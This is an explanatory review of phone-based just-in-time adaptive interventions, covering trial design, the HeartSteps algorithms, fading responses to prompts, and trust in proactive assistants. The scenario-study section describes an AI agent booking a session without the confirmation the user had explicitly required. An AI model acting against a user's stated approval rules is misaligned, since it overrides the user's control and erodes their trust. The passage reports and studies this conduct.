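# Just-in-time adaptive interventions delivered by language models: design, trust and repeated system-initiated contact

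## How a just-in-time adaptive intervention works

A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a program, usually on a phone, that repeatedly uses a person's current state and setting to decide whether to offer support and, if so, which kind. Researchers have built JITAIs to help people walk more, stop smoking, drink less, sleep better and cope with eating disorders. The support is usually a short message, such as a suggestion to take a walk or a reminder of a skill from therapy. A participant agrees to the program once but doesn't request individual messages, so each message is a system-initiated contact. Sending nothing is often the right choice, and much of the design work goes into recognising when it is.

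The idea grew out of simpler tools. Around 2008 and 2009, researchers were testing text-message programs for college smokers and for people who wanted to lose weight. Psychologists were already using ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer short questionnaires several times a day, to record moods and cravings as they happened. Phones and wristbands then let researchers track some of a person's state from minute to minute without asking. Nahum-Shani, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, gave this work its standard vocabulary. They complained that many designers had made "minimal use of empirical evidence, theory, or accepted treatment guidelines", and they broke a JITAI into components that a designer should be able to justify individually.

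### The six components

The distal outcome is the long-term goal, such as regular physical activity a year from now. No single message can have a visible effect on that goal, so the designer also picks a proximal outcome, the short-term effect that a message aims at, such as steps in the next half hour. The designer assumes that the proximal outcome contributes to the distal one. Extra steps at three o'clock, for example, serve the long-term goal only if the person does not make up for them by sitting all evening. van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, found only five JITAIs for mental health in the literature up to August 2023. One of them, a program for military personnel with insomnia, had no stated proximal outcome, so its designers lack a quick test of whether a given sleep tip had any effect.

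Decision points are the times at which the system decides whether to make contact. They can be set at fixed hours, follow an event, or be almost continuous. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, Amara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 programs for people aged 10 to 25 and found that daily or event-triggered decision points were more common than almost continuous ones. SenseSupport, a program for bulimia in the review, is an example of the almost continuous kind, taking a glucose reading every five minutes to detect fasting or binge eating.

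At each decision point, the system checks its tailoring variables, the information about the person or setting that it uses to decide. Some show whether there is anything to respond to, either a moment of vulnerability, such as rising stress in someone who has just quit smoking, or a moment of opportunity, such as 15 free minutes on a dry afternoon. Others concern receptivity, the person's ability and willingness to take in and use a message at that moment. *Advancing mobile health interventions*, from the University of Michigan research center d3c, requires both before a message is sent, so a person in need who cannot attend to a message should not get one. Designers often omit the receptivity check. Of the five mental health programs, only one, for depressive rumination, listed it among its variables.

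Tailoring variables come from questionnaires or from passive sensing, which collects data from a phone or wearable without asking the person to report anything. Of the 62 JITAIs in the scoping review *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, 55% relied on self-report alone and 13 programs relied on passive sensing alone. A questionnaire is itself a system-initiated contact, so a program that asks five times a day how a person feels uses up some of their patience before it offers any help.

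The remaining components are the intervention options, which are the kinds of support the system can offer and always include doing nothing, and the decision rule, which uses the tailoring variables to choose among them. For example, the rumination program asks five times a day whether something stressful happened in the past three hours. If so, it checks whether the event set off rumination and whether the person is free to engage. It sends a message or exercise, matched to the kind of trigger, only if all the answers are yes.

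### A day with five decision points

Marta, an invented office worker, wants to be more active and wears a wristband that counts her steps. Her program has five decision points, two and a half hours apart. Its rule is to suggest a short walk, indoors when it is raining, if she has taken fewer than 250 steps in the past hour and is available, meaning that she is not walking or driving and her calendar shows no meeting. Otherwise the program sends nothing. The proximal outcome is her step count in the 30 minutes after each decision point, and the distal outcome is her average daily step count three months later.

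| Time | Data at the decision point | Choice | Steps in the next 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | 90 steps in the past hour; at her desk, no meeting; rain | Message: walk up and down the stairs | 310 |
| 12:00 | 140 steps in the past hour; walking now | Silence (unavailable) | 1,150 |
| 14:30 | 60 steps in the past hour; in a meeting until 15:30 | Silence (unavailable) | 20 |
| 17:00 | 1,400 steps in the past hour; free | Silence (no need) | 700 |
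| 19:30 | 110 steps in the past hour; at home, free; dry | Message: walk round the block | 45 |

At noon, a suggestion to walk would reach Marta when she is already walking to lunch. At 14:30 she has hardly moved, so her need is greatest, but she is in a meeting, where a buzzing phone would annoy her and produce no steps. At 19:30 the rule makes the wrong choice because she is cooking, which the data could not show. She is available by the program's definition but not receptive. Designers run into this gap constantly because sensors detect walking or driving much more easily than willingness to receive a suggestion.

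Marta averaged 178 steps after the two messages and 623 after the three times the program sent nothing. This doesn't show that the messages did harm, because the rule sends them only when she has been sitting, and the difference mostly reflects that timing. To judge their effect, we need to know what she would have done at the same kind of moment without a message.

A micro-randomized trial answers this by randomizing each participant again at every decision point, often hundreds of times. In a trial version of Marta's program, chance replaces the step rule: whenever she is available, the program in effect flips a coin between a message and silence. The effect of a message is then

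effect = (average steps after a message, when available) − (average steps after silence, when available).

With three available moments a day, she would be randomized 126 times in six weeks. One person's step counts are noisy, so researchers pool data from many participants. The same data also test the rule for sending messages. Suppose that after a sedentary hour people average 260 steps with a message and 220 without, and that after an active hour they average 400 either way. That result would support the threshold on recent steps. Researchers could not make this comparison if the program randomized only when the rule already favoured a message.

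Marta's schedule resembles that of the first HeartSteps trial, whose results come in the next section. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes how the trial randomized activity suggestions for 37 adults over 42 days, up to five times a day at times the participants had picked. It sent nothing to anyone whose sensor data showed them walking. Researchers can also randomize between kinds of support. In a smoking study that d3c uses as its example, participants answer two questions six times a day for ten days, and each time the system randomly assigns them no prompt, a low-effort strategy or a more demanding one. Trials like these can also show whether a prompt's effect shrinks over time.

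### Three ways to make the decision

Marta's program uses a fixed rule that anyone can read, check and change, which is an advantage in health care. Haag, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Last JITAI?* that such rules are hard to scale. Five yes-or-no tailoring variables produce 32 possible situations and ten produce 1,024, and no theory of behaviour is good enough to specify the right response to each. Finding those responses by experiment takes repeated trials with real users. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* also starts from the cost of such deployments. A fixed rule also treats Marta the same in her third month as on her first day, however she has responded.

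A learning algorithm adapts the intervention to each user. It usually uses either reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and favours those that earn better results, or a contextual bandit, a simpler relative that learns from feedback which of a few options works best in which circumstances. StayWell, the texting program in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, fits a separate linear regression for each person. Each day the algorithm picks one of six categories of mental health tip or no message, and one of three time windows, aiming to raise the person's mood rating. That makes 19 possible choices, counting no message as one, so trying each once would take almost three weeks. The regression can use results from one choice to estimate similar ones, so it needs less time than that, but it still begins more or less by guessing. Engineers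 call this the cold start, and it happens in the weeks when a new user is deciding whether the program is any good. Haag and colleagues worry that badly placed early messages will drive people away before the algorithm has learned enough to stop sending them.

The newest candidate is a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to estimate which token (roughly a word or part of one) is likely to come next. It writes by making this prediction repeatedly. *A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions* (Shah, Buis and colleagues, 2026) explains to health researchers how to use these models in practice. Designers can steer the model with a prompt, a written set of instructions and examples, without retraining it. The model can use only what fits in its context window, the amount of text it can consider at one time. Sensor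 data must first be translated into text, so the model would receive Marta's wristband readings as a sentence or two, such as "Tuesday, 14:30, 60 steps in the past hour, meeting until 15:30."

A language model can do either or both of two jobs in a JITAI. It can write the message, replacing a prewritten template with text generated for this person on this occasion. It can also replace the decision rule, using a description of Marta's situation to decide whether to send anything. Haag and colleagues proposed both, partly because language models can handle missing and loosely structured information that a conventional rule couldn't, and partly because templates grow repetitive. (A section below covers their comparison of GPT-4 with clinicians, which tested the two jobs together.) A cautious team might keep a fixed rule for timing and let the model write only the messages, so that a strange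 output could affect the wording but not the timing.

The main weakness here is unpredictability. The model generates its output by probability, so the same situation can produce a different decision on another run, and the text may contain a confidently stated falsehood, known as a hallucination. Shah and colleagues recommend guardrails, which are checks on the model's input and output. In their coaching system for people with systemic sclerosis, a chronic disease, these checks look for signs of self-harm in what users write and flag replies that discuss diagnosis or dosage. A language model also does not learn from Marta's responses unless someone puts them in the prompt. In the experiment reported in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), the model decided each time whether to send a message, with no record of earlier ones. A model set up this way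 cannot take into account that it has already written to someone three times that day.

### Why repeated contact depends on trust

Lee and Park (2025), in *Understanding Disengagement in AI-based Just-in-Time Mobile Health Interventions*, separate pull designs, in which the user opens an app to get help, from push designs, in which the system sends a prompt unasked. People can ignore a pull design they dislike, but a push design keeps interrupting them until they stop it, which takes one tap in the phone's settings. A push program therefore depends on the user's continued permission, which in turn depends on trust, meaning confidence in the system and willingness to rely on what it says or does.

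Each message uses up a little of that permission. Conroy, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Temporal Dynamics of Treatment Receipt in a Text Message Intervention* that reading one text takes hardly any effort but interrupts what the person is doing, and that the effort adds up over months. Marta's fixed rule sends about two messages a day, or 84 in six weeks. If each message carries a 1% chance that she mutes the program for good, the probability that she is still reachable at the end is 0.99^84, or about 43%. If the chance is 0.2%, the probability is about 85%, even though the messages could be worded identically.

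Messages also affect one another. Marta cannot judge a message before reading it, so she decides whether to read it based on the sender's earlier messages. If the program had buzzed during her 14:30 meeting, it would have irritated her for a few seconds and perhaps led her to swipe away the next message by reflex, even if it was a good one. A micro-randomized trial that counts steps for 30 minutes after each message will capture the benefit of good messages but miss much of this delayed harm, unless the analysts look for it in later responses.

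Lee and Park gave 54 college students an app that sounded an alarm after 50 minutes of sitting and offered about ten US cents for walking 100 steps in the next ten minutes. Over eight weeks, the share of alarms that students acted on fell from 53% to 22%. In interviews, students blamed the decline on boredom with the repeated prompt and on alarms that broke their concentration. Some had also stopped trusting the feedback because they thought the app miscounted their activity. Because no group received fewer alarms, it is unclear how much of the decline the alarms themselves caused, but the interviews suggest that more than one process contributed.

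Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated kind of message, as when a person barely notices an alarm any more. Intervention fatigue is a weariness with the whole program that leads people to ignore, mute or delete it. The remedies presumably differ. Fresh wording or a new sound may revive a response dulled by habituation, whereas a person with intervention fatigue needs fewer messages, and cleverer ones will not help much.

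The evidence on how often to prompt people is mixed. In a blood-pressure trial, *Engagement in mHealth-Prompted Self-Measured Blood Pressure Monitoring*, patients prompted daily engaged less than those prompted weekly, and the researchers suspected habituation. In a trial of a stress-management app, *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage*, people viewed about the same percentage of notifications whether they came daily or occasionally, and sensor-driven timing did no better than a fixed schedule. Repetitive content put some of them off. Young people consulted for a review by Guan and colleagues complained of "notification fatigue", though few of the reviewed studies had measured it.

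### Trust, engagement and benefit

Researchers mostly count whether people open a message, click on it or reply. These measures of engagement don't necessarily reflect trust or health benefit. Conroy and colleagues sent ten adults five texts a day for four months and paid them $15 a week if they confirmed at least 75% of the texts. The participants confirmed 98.3% of 5,598 messages and replied only slightly more slowly as the months went by. They answered general trivia as fast as messages about exercise. The payment probably explains much of this engagement. We can infer very little from it about whether the participants trusted the program, and nothing about whether they moved more.

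An intervention benefits a user when it changes the outcome, which can happen even if the log shows no engagement. If Marta sees "stairs?" on her lock screen and goes for a walk without touching the phone, the software records an unopened notification. For this reason, Lee and Park warn that app-usage figures can understate what a push design achieves. They also describe "happy abandonment", in which people quit because they have reached their goal. On a usage chart, this looks the same as quitting because they dislike the app.

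Trust can also differ from engagement and benefit. At 19:30 Marta may trust the program entirely and still ignore it because she is busy cooking. The blood-pressure trial found that patients who engaged more also had a greater drop in blood pressure. But people with more time or motivation may both answer their texts and look after their health, so that link does not establish that engagement caused the drop. To show benefit, researchers need to compare sending a message with sending none. To measure trust, they have to ask people about it or run the program long enough to see who switches it off.

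## HeartSteps and the fading response to repeated prompts

HeartSteps is a phone program that suggests short walks during the day. Predrag Klasnja of the University of Michigan, Susan Murphy of Harvard University and their colleagues have developed it over about a decade. They have randomized its prompts since the first version. In the first trial, the prompts worked very well at the start, but their effect faded, and much of the team's later work addresses that decline.

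### The first trial

The first micro-randomized trial of HeartSteps enrolled 44 adults for six weeks, and the team's later analyses include 37 of them. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team first planned a decision point every minute. Earlier data on working people then showed that step counts varied most around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner, which suggested that prompts could change activity most at those times. So each participant picked five daily decision points around them.

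At each decision point, available participants were randomly assigned to receive a walking suggestion (probability 0.3), a suggestion to break up sitting (0.3) or nothing (0.4). Walking suggestions took two to five minutes to carry out, and suggestions to break up sitting took one or two. The program tailored suggestions to the person's location, the weather, the time of day and the day of the week. Participants could switch suggestions off for up to eight hours at a time. The proximal outcome was the step count over the next 30 minutes. The team thought that 15 minutes would give people too little time to act, and that a full hour would include so much ordinary walking that a small effect would be hard to detect.

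The team wanted people to receive two suggestions a day, a number it considered tolerable. In pilot testing, participants missed about one a day because they had left the phone in a bag or coat pocket, so the team raised the average number sent to three. The trial therefore measured the effect of sending a prompt, whether or not anyone read it. If people missed a third of the prompts and those did nothing, the effect of a prompt that someone saw would be 1.5 times the size reported below.

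The average over a whole trial can hide a change in the effect. Here are seven available moments from one participant's first week and seven from her sixth, with invented step counts:

| Week | Steps after a prompt | Steps after silence | Difference between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520, 410, 480, 390 (average 450) | 300, 180, 240 (average 240) | +210 |
| 6 | 260, 310, 190, 280 (average 260) | 250, 220, 280 (average 250) | +10 |

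Pooling the two weeks gives an effect of 110 steps, which is wrong for both. Researchers therefore also let the estimated effect change with the day of the study.

In the real trial, averaged over six weeks and both kinds of suggestion, a prompt added 35 steps to an average of 253, or 14%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions added 59 steps, or 24%. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect, perhaps partly because a step counter barely registers a minute of stretching.

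At the start of the study, though, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling what people would otherwise have walked in that half hour. Suggestions of any type added 167 steps at the start. If the effect of a walking suggestion fell at a constant rate from 271 steps and averaged 59, it reached zero around the end of the fourth week, and prompts in the last two weeks had no effect or reduced walking. The effect may instead have dropped faster and then levelled off, leaving some benefit. We cannot tell which happened from these two figures alone.

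The decline may be due to habituation or intervention fatigue. A more encouraging possibility is that some participants had learned to walk without being prompted, which would raise step counts when no prompt was sent and so shrink the measured effect. These estimates also apply to people who received about three prompts a day. The same suggestion sent twice a week might have kept its effect for much longer.

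### Learning when to hold back

The team's analysis of the first trial suggested that after many recent prompts, the next prompt had a smaller immediate effect and later step counts were lower. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) built this into a learning algorithm for the second version of the program, which they designed for a 90-day trial with people with mildly raised blood pressure.

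The HeartSteps team started with a contextual bandit whose reward, the result it tries to increase, is the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes. A bandit treats each decision as separate, so it ignores any effect a prompt at noon has on how someone responds at five.

Thompson sampling lets a bandit algorithm keep experimenting while the evidence is thin. The algorithm maintains a probability distribution for the effect of a prompt, draws one value from it at random and acts as if that value were true. Suppose it estimates that a prompt adds 40 steps for Marta at her desk on a weekday afternoon, with a standard deviation of 50. (The example uses steps instead of their logarithm for simplicity.) A draw from this bell curve is above zero 79% of the time, so she gets a prompt with probability 0.79. If many more afternoons confirm the 40 steps and shrink the standard deviation to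 20, the probability rises to 0.98. If they instead lower the estimate to minus 10, with the same standard deviation of 20, it falls to 0.31.

On its own, Thompson sampling would send too many prompts, because it considers only the next half hour and a prompt tends to do its harm later. Liao and colleagues therefore gave the program a running measure of recent dosage:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the program has sent any prompt since the last decision point (+ 0 if not).

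With five decision points a day, a prompt keeps 77% of its original weight after a day and 17% after a week. The dosage settles at about 8 for someone who receives two prompts a day and approaches 20 for someone prompted at every decision point.

Each night the program uses this measure to estimate how much one more prompt would reduce later steps. It runs a simplified model of the person's future in which a prompt affects later steps only by raising the dosage. It adds up the expected later rewards with and without the prompt, and the difference is the delayed loss at that dosage. The next day, the program sends a prompt only if the value it draws for the immediate effect is greater than the delayed loss. In the example of Marta's afternoon, the estimated immediate effect is 40 steps, with a standard deviation of 50. If the delayed loss is 30 steps, the probability of a prompt falls from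 0.79 to 0.58. If she has received many prompts that week and the loss is 60 steps, it falls to 0.34. The estimated effect over the next half hour is the same in all three cases, and the probability falls only because of the prompt's expected effect on later half hours.

The team also kept every probability of sending a prompt between 0.1 and 0.8. This stops the algorithm from settling on one choice too early, and it lets researchers later compare moments with and without a prompt. If the program almost always prompted on sunny days, they would have hardly any sunny moments without a prompt. With some of both, they can correct for the uneven mix by giving more weight to choices that were unlikely at the time.

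Step counts also vary for reasons that no sensor records, such as a sick child or a visit to a shopping centre. The algorithm does not have to predict this variation because it codes each choice as 1 for a prompt or 0 for no prompt, then subtracts the probability of prompting. At a 60% chance of prompting, a prompt counts as +0.4 and no prompt as −0.6. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average to zero, so a poor forecast of someone's ordinary walking does not bias the estimated effect of a prompt.

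The data from the first trial gave the algorithm its initial estimates, which reduced the cold-start problem. In those data, steps in the previous 30 minutes predicted steps in the next 30 very well, but they did not significantly predict how many steps a prompt would add. A rule like Marta's, which prompts people because they have been sitting, may therefore pick moments when they are inactive without picking moments when a prompt works better. Liao and colleagues let the effect of a prompt vary with dosage, location, app use and how much the person's activity at that time of day had varied over the past week.

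One limitation is that the algorithm gives little weight to later outcomes. In the team's simulations, the best setting usually discounted future rewards by 10% per decision point. Steps walked two days later then count for about a third of their value, and steps walked a week later for less than 3%. The calculation would therefore barely change if a person became steadily more irritated and deleted the app in the second month.

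### Simulated and real users

Liao and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users built from the records of the 37 participants. It earned more total reward than a standard Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of them. The simulated users became less responsive as the dosage rose, as the algorithm assumes, so the test shows that it works if that assumption is correct.

The team then looked at the first eight people to use the algorithm in the field. Seven of them walked more in the half hour after a decision point than they had in an initial week without prompts, and the average gain across all eight was 125 steps. That comparison has no control group, and joining a walking study changes many things besides the prompts. The individual records are more informative. One participant went from 369 steps to 330, and the estimated effect of a prompt on this person dropped below zero, but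 the algorithm kept prompting with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. It did so because it uses Thompson sampling, in which an uncertain estimate slightly below zero still produces many draws above zero. Liao and colleagues judged this rate too high for a program meant to be used for months.

Another participant responded strongly at first, averaging 575 steps against 344 in the first week, and the algorithm sent many prompts as a result. The estimated effect then began to fall around July 10. The dosage adjustment had been lowering the probability of a prompt slightly all along, but not by enough, and the probability did not fall much until July 16. The team began revising the algorithm and suggested that a program should prompt less when it has little evidence that prompts help. This reverses the usual advice to explore more when uncertain, but it makes sense here because each experiment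 uses up some of the participant's patience.

### ADAPT and the long term

By 2026 HeartSteps had been deployed four times, with changes in the participants, the technology and the content (*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, 2026). In the second and third versions, the team aimed to send an average of 1.5 prompts a day to break up sitting, spread evenly over the moments when a person could receive one (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*). HeartSteps II followed overweight but otherwise healthy adults in Southern California for a year. Long studies like this lose a lot of data, and the analysis in *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used ten participants chosen partly because they had less than 40% of their key measures missing.

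The newest work is ADAPT, a three-month micro-randomized trial for people who are finishing or have recently finished cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised recovery program after heart trouble. Participants wear a Fitbit, and twice a day they have a 0.5 probability of getting an activity suggestion. The clinical trial website Decentrialz lists a planned size of 60. By late July 2026, 43 people had completed the trial.

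In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) used these data to design an algorithm for a larger trial, scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. The trial will enrol 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks, and the algorithm will time suggestions for roughly half of them.

The algorithm now tries to improve a weekly questionnaire score for how being active feels, instead of maximizing steps in the next half hour, because people who enjoy activity are more likely to keep it up. Experts on the team drew a causal diagram (the "DAG" of the title, a chart with arrows from causes to effects) with two routes from a suggestion to that score. On the beneficial route, a suggestion leads to more activity and a better expectation of how activity will feel, which raises the score at the end of the week. On the harmful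 route, too many or badly timed suggestions make the program seem less useful, so the person engages less, which lowers the score a week or more later.

The program estimates how useful each person finds it from how often they open pages in the app, wear the Fitbit and complete the daily survey. Participants also answer weekly questions about whether the app is useful and helpful, but the fitted formula gave those answers a weight of zero because the daily signals already contained the same information. Leaving them out is practical because the most fed-up people are the least likely to answer a survey. But the algorithm then cannot distinguish someone who has lost faith in the program from someone who is on holiday without a Fitbit.

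The algorithm looks much further ahead than its predecessor. It discounts future scores by 10% per week, so a score ten weeks away still counts for about a third of its full value. This longer view leaves it with little feedback. Over 36 weeks a person passes 432 decision points but produces at most 36 weekly scores, and the algorithm has to estimate which of the 12 decisions in a week affected the score.

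Liu and colleagues tested several variants in a simulator based on 28 of the 43 participants, after excluding eight people with too little data and seven who already felt so good about exercise that their scores had almost no room to rise. Each of 200 simulated trials had 75 patients. The standard version of the algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. The only variant that beat random sending divides each weekly score among that week's decisions, using what happened after each one, such as steps over the next four hours. Its advantage was small when the simulated effect of suggestions was fitted to the real data, and became clear only when the team made that effect much stronger.

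This result is discouraging for personalization. The algorithm learns separately for each patient, from a starting point based on earlier participants, and nine months may be too short for it to learn much about one person. Liao and colleagues had already suggested pooling data from similar participants during a trial, which would base each estimate on more data but risk treating unusual people as typical.

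### How well template programs work

HeartSteps has had more careful testing than most programs of its kind. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 studies in adults, with 6,939 participants, found in a search up to June 2026. Nearly all of the programs predate the use of language models. Eighteen studies were conventional randomized trials, in which chance assigns each person once to the program or to a comparison group. The reviewers rated three at low risk of bias, eight at moderate risk and seven at high risk, mainly because of missing data and weak measurement.

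Only four of the trials reported step counts completely enough to combine. Their combined result was a gain of 534 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. This average covers programs with very different effects. The highest result, a gain of 1,327 steps, came from a pilot with 39 older adults in which the comparison group watched an educational video. The lowest, a loss of 202, came from a Dutch trial in which the comparison group had an app that only counted steps.

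Yang and colleagues conclude that JITAIs may beat minimal support but have not been shown to add much to a cheap, static app. A trial with 220 heart patients supports this concern, since the program produced no significant gain in steps over a smartwatch with a basic app. But in a trial with 602 adults with high blood pressure, the program added 489 steps a day even though the comparison group also had a Fitbit and a blood-pressure monitor. Another trial, with young cancer survivors, found a gain of 371 steps a day over a package of Fitbit, scale and website. JITAIs may do better outside physical activity, since van Genugten and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found moderate to large effects on outcomes such as weight loss and smoking cessation, even against treatments that were not JITAIs.

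A bigger gap is that most of the studies were too short to show whether a benefit lasts. Twenty of the 37 ran for 12 weeks or less, and only eight ran for 25 weeks or more.

Four of the seven micro-randomized trials in the review found an immediate effect. The effect of prompts has also faded in trials other than HeartSteps. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* reports a six-week trial with 93 students, in which texts seemed to raise step counts but the effect decreased with time. In a six-month trial with 108 cardiac rehabilitation patients, text messages raised steps over the next hour by 10% among Apple Watch users and 17% among Fitbit users during the first 30 days. The follow-up analysis, *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, focused on those 30 days and on the study as a whole, because the effect had appeared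 early. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* reports a six-month trial with 287 adults with high blood pressure, which found no significant effect overall but a 4% gain among the less active.

BariFit, a program for people who have had weight-loss surgery, sent activity suggestions much like those of HeartSteps by text message. Its 23 participants walked 1,866 more steps a day at the end than at the beginning, but the randomized suggestions had no significant effect on the steps that followed them. People recovering from surgery and losing weight may well walk more without prompts. The 125-step gain among the HeartSteps pilot users may also have had other causes.

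### Why people stop responding

A micro-randomized trial measures well how the response to prompts fades, but it provides little data on people who drop out. Someone who mutes the app or stops wearing the wristband produces no more step counts, so the later estimates describe those who stayed, who presumably minded the prompts least. If so, the response declined more across all participants than the published curves suggest.

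Interviews and surveys suggest some reasons why responses fade. Lee and Park's students blamed boredom, interruptions and miscounted activity. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people with chronic disease, all feasibility or pilot studies. Barriers to use included burden, intrusiveness, technical difficulties, doubts about the program's value and worries about privacy.

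The HeartSteps dosage variable increases by 1 for a suggestion whether the person has read it twenty times or never seen it, so it doesn't measure boredom. To find out how much of the fading comes from stale wording, researchers would have to vary the text while holding the number of prompts fixed, as a later trial did when it combined a bandit algorithm with a language model.

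## What one unwanted action does to trust: a scenario study of proactive assistants

Step counts from HeartSteps showed that people responded less and less to its prompts, but not whether they also trusted the program less. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), at KAIST in South Korea and the University of Minnesota, asked about trust directly in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, published in September 2026. They had 30 people read logs of AI agents (language models that can use tools such as a calendar or a shopping account) and rate how much they would trust the agents. The agents often acted without a request, much as a JITAI does.

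In one log, someone takes a language class after work, keeps putting off the revision and connects an agent to the class app and a calendar. On day 1 the user writes, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On day 2 the agent proposes a 15-minute session on café phrases, waits for approval and books it. The user repeats the instruction on day 3. On day 4 the agent books a session on asking for directions and sets a reminder without confirmation, then reports what it has done. It makes no other mistake. The slot is free, the session covers the right material, and the user can delete both entries in seconds.

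Each of the four logs covered a simulated week. In some, the agent always respected the user's wishes about asking first, and in others it went against them occasionally or repeatedly. In some missteps, unlike the one on day 4, the agent kept asking for approval after the user had told it to go ahead. The work itself was always correct. Participants rated their trust as of days 2, 4 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 5.

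Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when a misstep followed good behaviour, and rose by 1.27 when good behaviour followed a misstep. A second misstep in a row lowered trust by another 0.44, while a second good action in a row raised it by only 0.17. In the sequence good, bad, good, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the appropriateness of the last action 4.71 out of 5. One participant explained that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

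On these averages, trust is 0.59 points lower after a misstep and the good action that follows it. At 0.17 points per good action, it would take three or four more to recover that loss. This is a rough estimate, because no log was that long and ratings near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

People who work with real machines show a similar pattern. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a construction robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully, fell to 57.0 after a failure, and recovered to 65.6 after an apology. Trust fell more after the failure than it had risen after the success, and the apology restored 44% of the loss.

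A program that takes the initiative can still gain trust overall, even if it loses trust faster than it gains it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which losses were 1.5 times as large as gains, close to the ratio of 1.46 in the study by Oh and colleagues. If every misstep loses 1.5 times as much trust as a good action gains, trust still grows as long as more than 60% of actions are good. In the simulation, a robot that succeeded 90% of the time lost 13% as much trust as it gained.

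Participants also seemed much more willing to forgive an agent for asking needlessly than for acting without approval. They chose between an agent that completed the work but ignored the user's wishes about asking first, and one that respected those wishes but left something out, such as the translation of one phrase. When the user had demanded approval, 68.3% of choices went to the agent that respected the user's wishes. When the user had handed the task over completely, only 15.0% did.

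### Help that competes with what the person is doing

Oh and colleagues also tested timing. In one scenario, the user has to finish a job application tonight, which needs 8 points of a 10-point AI allowance. The agent offers to write up the user's work history for a different application, which would take 6 points. The agent can do this now, or overnight once the allowance renews.

Participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work in only 26.7% of cases. They accepted help prepared while they slept in 97.8%, even though it contained errors they would have to fix in the morning. This gap reflects more than the interruption, because the immediate help would also have used up something the user needed that evening. A better comparison for a phone prompt is the scenario in which immediate help took only ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline. There, 64.4% still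 preferred the overnight version. That is a much weaker preference, and a walking suggestion takes far less than ten minutes to read.

A JITAI also can't delay every message. A weekly summary can wait until Marta is free, but a suggestion to go for a walk during a 15-minute dry spell is useless the next morning.

### When to act unasked

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) argued that a program should act without being asked only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. He described LookOut, a program that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could open the calendar and fill in the appointment.

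There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Let p be the probability that the user wants it, B the benefit of acting when they do, and C the cost of acting when they don't. The program should act if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

The threshold for acting depends on the situation. The program needs to be more certain when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm. Horvitz added a third option, asking the user, which does less harm than a wrong action and less good than a right one. LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked at medium ones and acted at high ones. Asking is of little use for a walking suggestion, because "Would you like a suggestion?" interrupts Marta as much as the suggestion would.

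Suppose a walking suggestion is worth 10 points to Marta if she can use it and −3 points if she can't, because it irritates her. The threshold for sending it is then a 3 / 13, or 23%, chance that she can use it. On an evening when the program estimates that chance at 30%, the expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.9 points, so it sends the suggestion. If she is working on something difficult and an unwanted interruption is worth −10 points, the threshold rises to 50%, and at the same 30% estimate the program sends nothing.

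Horvitz treated each decision separately, so his rule leaves out the effect of an unwanted message on later ones. Suppose the program has 50 messages left to send, worth an average of 2 points each, or 100 in total. An unwanted message makes her trust the program less and lowers that total by 3%, while a welcome one raises it by 2%, roughly the ratio that Oh and colleagues found. The benefit of a welcome message then rises from 10 to 12 points, and the loss from an unwanted one rises from 3 to 6. If there is a 30% chance that she will welcome the message, its expected value is 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 6 = −0.6, so the program should not send it.

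| Messages still to come | Benefit if welcome | Cost if unwanted | Send if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 50 | 12 | 6 | 33% |
| 200 | 18 | 15 | 45% |

So a program should be most selective at the start, when most of its messages are still to come. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference that fits this, which is that users typically want a system to take little initiative at first and more as they get used to it. The HeartSteps algorithm also subtracts a delayed loss, but it subtracts the same amount whether or not the prompt was welcome. Finding real numbers to replace the 2% and 3% is hard, because it would take a trial that follows people long enough to see how one bad message changes their response to later ones.

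### How well agents judge what people want

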